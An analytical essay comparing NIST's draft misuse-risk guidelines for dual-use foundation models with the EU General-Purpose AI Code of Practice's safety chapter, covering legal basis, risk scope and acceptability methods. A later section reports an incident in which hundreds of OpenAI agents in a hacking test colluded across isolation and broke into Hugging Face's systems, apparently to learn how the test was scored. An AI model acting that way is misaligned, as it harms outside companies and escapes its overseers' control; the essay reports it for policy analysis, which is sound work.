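# NIST's Misuse-Risk Drafts and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Compared

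## The two documents and their legal basis

NIST AI 800-1 and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are guidance for companies that build the most capable AI models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce, released NIST AI 800-1 as a draft in July 2024 and released an expanded draft in January 2025. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter (the EU code) and the second American draft (the NIST draft) address much the same problem. A company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers has to find out whether the danger is real, decide what protections the model needs and judge whether to release it.

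Both texts are voluntary, but the EU code is one way for providers to meet legal duties that apply whether or not they follow it. The NIST draft is not tied to any such duties.

The two documents share some vocabulary. A foundation model, which EU law calls a general-purpose AI model, is a model trained on a broad mass of data that people can put to many uses. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that help determine its output for a given input, and whoever holds them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or screening what users type and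 what the model returns. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people act as attackers to find flaws, including ways around the safeguards.

### Executive Order 14110 and the NIST drafts

President Joe Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines to help developers of AI, "especially of dual-use foundation models", red-team their models. A sub-paragraph widened the task to include guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models. This is why an instruction about red-teaming led to a document on managing risk from the planning of a model to its use by the public. The order exempted AI used as a component of a national security system.

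The work went to NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A second mandate came on 24 October 2024, when a presidential memorandum on national security directed the institute to write guidance on how developers should test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models.

"Dual-use" normally describes goods with both civilian and military uses. In the order the term has a more exact sense. A dual-use foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of its training data, without labels from people). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and suits a wide range of contexts. Above all, it performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the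 national economy, or public health or safety. The definition comes with three examples of such capabilities:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, against a wide range of targets;
- permitting a model to evade human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation.

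The definition is based on a model's underlying capability, so safeguards against these uses do not exempt a model. It sets no threshold for computing power and no procedure for listing models, so developers using the NIST draft have to judge for themselves whether their models qualify.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to include the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". This requirement briefly connected the guidelines to binding law, although nobody had to follow them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending that connection.

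The institute released the first draft on 26 July 2024, the last day of the 270-day period, and the second on 15 January 2025, five days before the rescission. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society had commented on the first draft. The revision put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. It also adapted the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them proportionately, and added an appendix on measurement methods. Two long appendices applied the full guidelines to specific risks, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyber misuse.

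NIST's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also has separate advice for groups other than the initial developer, including cloud companies, platforms that host models, firms that adapt models or build applications on them, app stores, outside evaluators, academic researchers, government agencies, and users. For example, a cloud company can guard the weights on its machines, and an app store can write terms of service that restrict misuse. The initial developer remains the main audience because it knows most about the model and controls how others first access it.

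NIST sets out seven objectives for an organisation that wants to manage misuse risk, meaning the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm:

1. Identify potential misuse risk, by forecasting before training what the model could do and who might abuse it.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk, by matching protections to the expected capabilities and setting aside the time and money for them.
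3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary), with attention to both outside thieves and insiders.
4. Measure misuse risk, by testing the model's capabilities and red-teaming its safeguards.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments, with safeguards in proportion to the risk.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse once the model is in use.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices.

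NIST divides its advice under each objective into practices, recommendations and documentation. The objective is the outcome to aim for, a practice is one suggested way of achieving it, and a recommendation is a detail that often determines whether the practice works. Documentation is the record that would let someone else check the developer's work. For example, one practice under the first objective is to draw up threat profiles before training. Its recommendations include identifying the malicious actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. The documentation consists of the list of profiles, an explanation of how the developer chose them and judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating the list.

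NIST describes the practices in its misuse-risk drafts as non-exhaustive examples and lets organisations meet the objectives in the way they consider appropriate and proportionate. A developer may substitute its own practice, and can then document it in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well.

This softness is due partly to NIST's lack of authority over the companies and partly to the state of the science. NIST acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict from a model's size or training data, that a test on one task may reveal little about another that seems related, and that few techniques exist for checking whether safeguards would work in real conditions. In a footnote, it adds that some of the objectives may not yet be fully achievable, so the practices mainly help developers move towards them. A regulator with full powers would also have found it hard to write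 precise rules.

### The AI Act and the EU code

The legal basis for the EU code is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose AI models and impose extra duties on providers of those classed as having systemic risk. "Provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops such a model and places it on the market.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024), a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose impact it considers equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure and change with every new release, so the legislators added a proxy. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point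 operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, based on an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI.

The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the 10^26 in the American order. The American order required companies above its threshold to report to the US government, whereas a provider in the EU above the European threshold faces the full set of duties on testing, mitigation and security, unless it can rebut the presumption.

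Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that early notice matters most for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

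The duties themselves are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act (2024). A provider in the class must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

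The legal definition of "systemic risk", which the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside Article 55, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The definition does not require anyone to intend the harm, whereas the NIST draft deals only with deliberate misuse.

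Article 55 of the EU AI Act is short and doesn't specify which tests are sufficient or how secure a provider's servers must be. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in these details. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, and companies, academics and civil society may take part. The codes were to be ready by 2 May 2025. If none was finished and adequate by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules instead, which presumably gave companies a reason to help with the code. The final text appeared almost ten weeks after the May deadline, about three weeks before the August one.

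*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) has since replaced this article's paragraph on how the EU assesses codes. The Commission now decides whether a code is adequate, and must take the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The 2024 wording also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the Union. The new paragraph omits this power, so a voluntary code can no longer become a general rule by that route. Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged.

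The Commission left the drafting to independent experts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists three chairs and six vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical mitigation and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and took comments between drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the whole code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, by the Cyprus-based EOC. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to many more providers.

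In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs explain that they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10^25 threshold may soon fail to pick out the most advanced models, since by some estimates hundreds of models will pass it within a few years. This matters in practice because a demanding code suits a handful of very large companies much better than it would suit a hundred smaller ones. The remedies they urged on the Commission included a higher threshold and a quick, reliable way for providers to contest the presumption.

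Companies that sign the EU code, its signatories, make ten commitments:

1. Safety and Security Framework: adopt, apply and update a company-wide plan for managing systemic risk.
2. Systemic risk identification: find the risks that a model may pose and write scenarios for them.
3. Systemic risk analysis: study each risk through research, model evaluations, estimates of probability and severity, and monitoring after release.
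4. Systemic risk acceptance determination: fix criteria in advance and proceed only if the risks meet them.
5. Safety mitigations: build protections into the model and the way people reach it.
6. Security mitigations: keep unauthorised people away from the model and its weights.
7. Safety and Security Model Reports: justify to the AI Office, model by model, why the risks are acceptable.
8. Systemic risk responsibility allocation: assign the work to named roles and give them resources.
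9. Serious incident reporting: track, document and report serious incidents by set deadlines.
10. Additional documentation and transparency: keep records and, where needed, publish summaries.

Most of these commitments have a close counterpart among NIST's seven objectives. The fourth is the clearest exception, because NIST has no separate step at which a developer declares a risk acceptable. It spreads that judgment across its objectives on planning and mitigation. Each EU commitment is divided into measures that usually begin with "Signatories will", while NIST's recommendations tend to begin with "Consider". The EU code does leave some room for other methods, since signatories recognise in its recitals that a provider may achieve equal or better safety through more efficient means of its own, and that such means deserve wider adoption.

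### What "voluntary" means in each case

Companies do not have to follow the NIST draft or explain why they don't. No statute refers to it, and no agency checks whether developers follow it. Its influence depends on whether companies find it useful and whether others, such as customers, insurers or courts, come to treat it as a measure of reasonable care.

Article 55 applies equally to companies that sign the EU code and those that do not. Article 55(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, gives three ways to show compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists, the provider may comply with it. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission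 to assess.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance by other methods. However, the code gives less protection than a harmonised standard would. A provider that complies with a standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, while a provider merely "may rely on" a code in making its case. A signatory that adheres poorly to the code gains little from signing.

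The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the timetable. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The two texts differ greatly in force, but the methods in both draw on earlier company frameworks and on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Company frameworks are developers' own policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Sixteen companies then signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate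 mitigation, and to publish frameworks on the subject before the next summit, in France in February 2025. No authority supervised the Seoul commitments, whereas a signatory to the EU code must send its framework, unredacted, to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

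## Which harms each document covers

Unlike the EU code, the NIST draft covers only deliberate misuse, and this affects how a developer looks for risks.

### How a developer finds risks under the NIST draft

The NIST draft recommends that developers start looking for risks before they train a model, by forecasting its abilities from proxy models, which are models already in use with similar capabilities. The best proxies are widely used and closely studied, because they provide evidence of how often people misuse such a model, how much it helps with harmful tasks and how well its safeguards work. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new one.

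The developer should also estimate how uncertain its forecast is, based on how much the planned model differs from the proxy and how reliable the tests on the proxy were. NIST suggests involving experts, possibly by letting them experiment with partly trained versions of the model. If the model might need stronger protections, the developer should consider testing it more often during development and planning extra safeguards. A good forecast would be most valuable for a model that can do something no deployed model can, but this method works least well for such a model.

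The developer then writes its threat profiles, which trace each harm task by task from the actor to the result. For example, a developer that expects its next model to be much better at finding software flaws might profile a criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital. The gang has to choose a target, get into its network, lock the patient records and collect a ransom without being caught. The model might help a lot with getting into the network but hardly at all with collecting the ransom. A government that wants to spy on the same hospital would need its own profile, because NIST treats different uses of the same capability as distinct threats.

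NIST breaks harms into tasks because a model often helps with only some of them. A model might give excellent advice on one step of making a weapon but add little danger if the actor has no laboratory or materials. For each profile, the developer therefore estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The developer considers how many people might attempt it, what motivates them, what physical barriers they face and what the model adds to the tools they already have.

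Much of this concerns people rather than software, as the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights in the digital age, pointed out in its comments on the second draft. It urged NIST to recommend that developers consult social scientists, who are better placed than technical researchers to find out how potential attackers behave or how abusive images spread.

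### What the NIST draft includes and leaves out

NIST's three main examples of misuse are using a model to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, and to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. NIST treats help with biological or chemical weapons as a potential future harm, and the abusive images as a harm that is already happening. The drafts also cover other harms that come from deliberate misuse and affect public safety or national security.

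A footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. The draft also leaves out smaller, specialised models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many of those too. For risks outside the draft's scope, NIST refers developers to other guidance, including its own AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling AI risks. As CDT observed, the draft does not help developers prevent unlawful discrimination or bias in their models.

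This scope fits poorly with the American definition of a dual-use foundation model, which counts evading human control among its examples of dangerous capabilities. A model could fall under the guidelines because it is good at escaping oversight, yet the guidelines would not cover the most obvious danger, that it escapes when nobody wants it to. A threat profile could still cover a person who deliberately sets such a model loose. But if the model evaded its developer's control during ordinary use, there would be no malicious actor to put in the profile.

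The mismatch probably arose because NIST reused an earlier definition. President Biden's executive order had defined the models by what they can do, and NIST adopted that definition when it wrote guidance on one kind of risk from them.

### The EU code's two routes

Companies that sign the EU code identify risks by two routes, and they have to follow both. Under Measure 2.1, Samwald and colleagues require every signatory to assess four specified systemic risks:

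- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

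A signatory has to keep all four risks on its list, analyse each one and show that it is acceptable, even if it thinks its model is harmless in that respect.

The second route is an open search for other risks. Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The signatory lists the risks of these types that its model might pose, drawing on many examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, harm to public mental health, the concentration of power, and illegal or hateful content. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and what it knows about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses.

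The signatory then decides which of these risks meet the AI Act's three conditions for a systemic risk, one of which is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It also considers other characteristics, such as whether the harm could outpace efforts to contain it, would be hard to reverse, or could be caused on a large scale by a few people. For every risk identified by either route, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

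The EU code's open search covers far more subjects than the NIST draft does, but signatories may still filter out a subject on its list of examples. The NIST draft is firmer on abusive sexual images, which it names as a core case of misuse, while the EU code lists them only among the examples for the open search. Models well short of the most advanced can produce such images, so a signatory could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and not assess it further.

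| Harm | NIST draft | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered if deliberate | Compulsory, including accidents |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Covered if deliberate | Compulsory |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Covered by name | Example for the open search |
| Mass manipulation | Not a named example, but possible if deliberate | Compulsory |
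| Loss of control over a model | Outside, unless someone exploits it deliberately | Compulsory |
| Unintended discrimination or loss of privacy | Outside | Example for the open search |

### Model propensities

The EU code also directs signatories to the sources of a risk, and Samwald and colleagues divide these into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do. Affordances and related factors concern its circumstances, such as its access to tools, the number of its users and how closely people supervise it. Propensities are what a model tends to do. The code's examples of propensities include:

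- acting against human intentions or values;
- "hallucinating", which means producing false statements as if they were fact;
- discriminatory bias;
- acting without reasonable regard for the law;
- resisting changes to its goals;
- colluding with other AI systems.

The NIST draft has no real counterpart to this list. Its threat profiles assume a person who is determined to cause harm, so the developer assesses how much the model could help that person. NIST treats a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests as a safeguard against such a person. The guidelines give the developer no reason to consider what the model might do without anyone requesting it.

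For a signatory of the EU code, considering a model's inclinations is an ordinary part of identifying risks. Two models might be equally good at breaking into computers, but one might be much more inclined to do so when it helps finish an unrelated task. A misuse assessment that measured only capabilities would rate them the same, while an assessment of loss of control should rate them differently.

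### Who wanted a shorter or a longer list

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, already included the four compulsory risks. It listed risks to fundamental rights, the environment and democratic processes separately as "other types of risks" for potential consideration. A signatory had to select one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

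The drafters said they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but better handled by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (on online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (on the power of very large technology companies).

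Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared AI models, wanted a shorter compulsory list. Its response to the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), accepted only cyber offence as concrete enough to measure and mitigate, and proposed moving the other three harms to the optional list, at least until the code's next review in two years. It cited a study that found the models of the time posed no immediate biological weapons risk. On manipulation, it argued that no convincing evidence showed better models played a major part in problems such as misinformation on social platforms, and that the draft left developers to decide what counted as harmful. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

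Hugging Face also worried that the burden would fall more heavily on small teams. Without an accepted scientific method for assessing a risk, no developer can prove that it has been careful enough. A large company can still produce results that look relevant, while a small team that relies on shared, published methods can't. This is a reasonable objection to requiring tests that nobody knows how to do well, but it is a less convincing reason for leaving a severe risk off the list, because the lack of a good test doesn't make the risk smaller.

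CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued for a longer list of risks. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and CDT argued that the drafters had read the definition too narrowly. The duties already apply only to the most advanced models, but the third draft also required each additional risk to arise specifically from those models' advanced capabilities. CDT thought this second test was unnecessary. It argued that a model's reach should count as well, because a flaw in a model that underlies many applications appears in all of them.

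The weak point in this argument is that the second test comes from the Act's own definition. But CDT also had an answer that accepted the test. It cited research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understand the dialect better. If that pattern holds more widely, some discrimination grows with capability and would qualify even on the drafters' reading.

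CDT's strongest argument is that the other laws the drafters relied on leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished applications, rather than to the models inside them. An application can contain a very powerful model and still fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Even the maker of a high-risk application must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information, and it may be unable to fix bias in a model it bought from someone else. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act doesn't require an assessment of fundamental rights. Data-protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide case by case when it does.

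The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the drafting groups, similarly warned that the third draft was moving away from the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

The final code kept all four compulsory risks, so Hugging Face did not get the shorter list it wanted. CDT got part of what it asked for. Samwald and colleagues turned the optional list into the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, and every signatory now compiles a list of candidates from them as a normal step. They also added public mental health and the concentration of power to the examples, replaced financial stability with the broader category of economic security, and added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. But risks to fundamental rights, unlike cyber offence, are still not compulsory, and the specificity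 test remains.

The final EU Code also changes the entry on loss of control. The third draft described an inability to oversee and control autonomous models that might lead to large-scale threats to safety or security, or bring about other systemic risks. The final text describes people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not mention the scale of the consequences. Scale still matters because it is part of the general definition of systemic risk, but the new wording makes it easier to recognise loss of control before it causes a disaster.

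### The case for each scope

The best argument for covering only misuse is that it gives a developer something definite to investigate. A threat profile has an actor with known resources and a series of tasks, and experts can check whether a model helps with each one. Evidence from past crimes can show whether the profile is realistic. CDT, which fought for a wider European list, accepted NIST's narrower scope because a single document could not practically cover every kind of risk. It added that planning ahead, thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards help with many other harms. On this view, a short document that companies can apply is better than a broad one that produces long reports on subjects nobody can yet measure.

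The EU code is open to that criticism. It is hard to say what a competent assessment of a model's effect on "non-human welfare" would involve, and signatories have a lot of discretion over which risks pass the filter. Intentional and unintentional harm may also need different methods. The drafting principles in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) acknowledged that assessment and mitigation might need to distinguish them, and gave misalignment, where a model acts against human intentions, as an example of unintentional risk.

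The argument for the broader scope is that unintended harms can be just as severe as intended ones. Discrimination can already affect millions of people without anyone wanting it. Unintended harm matters more as developers build agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A framework that starts from a malicious person will miss cases where the agents themselves take the harmful steps.

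On balance, the broader scope is better for severe risks, as long as the compulsory part stays short. A developer can write a loss-of-control scenario much as it would write a threat profile, with a chain of events and points where it could intervene. Loss of control is hard to test for, which is a reason to report results cautiously. The case for a very long list of social harms is weaker, because a model developer often has little evidence about how its customers' applications affect society.

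### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face later suffered a kind of attack that a misuse framework doesn't cover. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

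METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

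The attack on a real company was an unintended result of a hacking test that OpenAI set the agents. It was not deliberate misuse in NIST's sense, so there was no malicious actor to name in a threat profile. Work under the NIST draft could still have helped indirectly, because a profile about criminals using the model for cyberattacks would have led the developer to measure the same abilities. NIST's objective on measurement also advises developers to avoid causing harm when they measure dangerous activities. But the recommendations under it cover how to get accurate results from the model and from the people who attack its safeguards, not how to keep the model contained during a test.

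The breach fits the EU code's description of loss of control much better. For several days OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents, although it could still act to contain them once it knew what had happened. Several of the model propensities listed in the code are relevant, including collusion between AI systems and disregard for the legally protected interests of others. The cyber-offence category may also apply, since its wording doesn't require a human attacker. The breach doesn't show that people could permanently lose control of a model, but it makes loss of control hard to dismiss as science fiction.

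It is less clear whether the code covers a model still in internal testing, because a provider's duties are tied to placing a model on the market. Article 55, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces, supports a broad reading because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The final code, by Samwald and colleagues, follows this approach. Signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using themselves. "Model" also generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, which developers often use in tests.

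The duties before release are lighter. During development, a signatory runs simpler evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or a change in the tools available to the model, and adds protections in response to the results. The code requires a full assessment by the time the model goes on the market, so a company could run a dangerous internal test before it had fully assessed the risk of loss of control. It could also argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never intends to release in the EU, and the code's references to development and use don't clearly settle that point.

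The European Commission's third draft was more specific about this danger. It gave the moment before a model receives network or internet access as an example of when to reassess the model's risks. It also required stronger security where testing methods made a model more dangerous, partly to prevent "harmful actions by the elicited model", meaning a model that testers have pushed to show the most it can do.

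It is unclear whether OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what signatories send the office, so the absence of a public notice would not show that OpenAI had failed to report the breach.

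## How each document decides whether a risk is acceptable

Once a developer has listed the harms its model might cause, it has to decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to go ahead. Tests might show that a model raises a novice's chance of growing a dangerous virus, but someone still has to decide how large a rise is too large. Neither document gives a number. A developer using the NIST draft estimates how much risk its model adds to what already exists and compares that with its own risk tolerance. A signatory of the EU code sets risk levels in advance, defined mainly by what a model can do, and justifies them to the AI Office.

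### The NIST method

The NIST draft starts from the developer's estimates of likelihood and harm for each threat profile, expressed in numbers or words. The developer compares these with what attackers could already do with existing tools, including other models, to find the marginal risk. The draft applies only to marginal risk, which its scope section describes as the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

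NIST gives no formula, but its appendix on chemical and biological misuse mentions three ways in which access to a model can raise the risk. More people might attempt an attack, more of the attempts might succeed, or a successful attack might do more harm. A simple equation can hold all three. Let N be the number of attempts over some period, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the average harm from a success. Then:

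marginal risk = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)

Figures marked 0 describe the world with existing tools only, and figures marked 1 describe the same world with the new model added. If the model changes only the chance of success, p, the marginal risk is N × H × (p₁ − p₀).

A very capable model can carry a low marginal risk if p₀ is already high. The same appendix calls the difference a model makes its "counterfactual effect" and notes that it varies between attackers. A model's advice may add little for a team of professionals who have a good laboratory and can already synthesise a known pathogen, but it could add much more for one person with little training. A single figure for the whole model would hide this difference, which is a good reason to make a separate estimate for each threat profile.

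These estimates can become too low or too high over time. A new tool may make an attack easier, or better screening of DNA orders may make it harder. NIST recommends revising the estimates as such things change. It also suggests recording how the developer's past predictions compare with the real effects of similar models already in use, where that information is available. This is one of the more useful items in the draft, because a developer that has underestimated a risk before has reason to distrust its next estimate.

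The developer then chooses protections for each dangerous capability. NIST recommends considering their benefits and drawbacks, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses may also hinder vaccine researchers. The developer also considers the risk in light of its risk tolerance, which is how much risk it is prepared to accept. Legal obligations may affect that tolerance. NIST also gives an increase in expected benefits as an example of something that changes it, so a company may accept more risk from a model that it expects to be more useful.

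Before release, the developer estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It makes a separate estimate for each planned form of release, since a model open to everyone poses a different risk from one open to a few vetted customers. If the developer can't adequately manage the risk, NIST advises it to determine whether to modify or delay the release. It could add safeguards, take more time to get a better estimate or give access to fewer people. For a model that no practical safeguard can protect, an appendix says that it may be appropriate to delay development as well. But the draft doesn't prohibit releasing a model whose risk is too high, so a developer could determine that the release should go ahead unchanged and still follow the wording of this practice.

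NIST also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer between estimated and real-world risk. Attackers may have more time than the people who tested the safeguards, and they will keep learning after release. The buffer should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. The definition is slightly awkward because a developer can't choose how far its estimate lies from reality. But it can assume the real risk will be higher and keep the estimated risk well below the most it would tolerate.

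### Where marginal risk came from

The idea of marginal risk came into NIST's draft from a debate about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed assessing how much danger these models add beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology such as web search. NIST cites the paper where it limits the draft's scope and again where it advises comparing a model with existing tools.

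Suppose testers find that a model can explain how a certain toxin works, but the same explanation is available in a university library. A developer who doesn't compare the model against this baseline might make the common mistake of restricting a useful model without making anyone safer.

In the debate about open weights, the baseline was fairly easy to describe, because one could compare the world in which a developer publishes a given model's weights with the world in which it doesn't. NIST extended this comparison to all dual-use foundation models, open or closed, and so to long series of releases in which each new model joins the baseline for the next. It doesn't say which existing models a developer should count in the baseline, or whether to include the developer's own earlier models.

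### The EU method

Signatories of the EU code also estimate the probability and severity of each risk. The code allows them to express the result as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", as a matrix, or as a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. It differs from the NIST draft mainly in how signatories decide whether the estimated risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk written into its company framework. It must base them on model capabilities, but may add other measures such as a model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a company might set a tier for cyber offence at the ability to break into a simulated corporate network without human help, which testers could measure by running the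 model against such a network.

A signatory may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four compulsory risks. It must therefore define measurable tiers even for loss of control and harmful manipulation, where tests are less mature than in cybersecurity. A poor measure could make a model seem safer than it is, but a company that has to name a measurable level will find it harder to dismiss a risk with a general assurance.

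A model can reach a high tier and still be acceptable if it has strong protections, because the framework also describes the safety and security measures the company would need at each tier. Including a tier that none of the company's models has reached makes the company plan ahead. For every risk with tiers, the company estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it includes the company's assumptions. A company that expects to pass the next tier in six months but needs a year to build the protections would discover the problem in time to change its plans.

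The signatory must then explain why its use of the tiers ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The overall risk matters because several risks might each fall just within their limits but be unacceptable together. In the Model Report, the signatory justifies in detail why the risks from a particular model are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These might include the discovery of an easy way to disable the safeguards. If one of these conditions occurred, the signatory would have to update the report.

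The EU code requires signatories to include a safety margin, whereas NIST only recommends considering one. Signatories must allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, or that someone will get around the safeguards. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The code sets no minimum size for the margin and requires only that it be appropriate for the risk.

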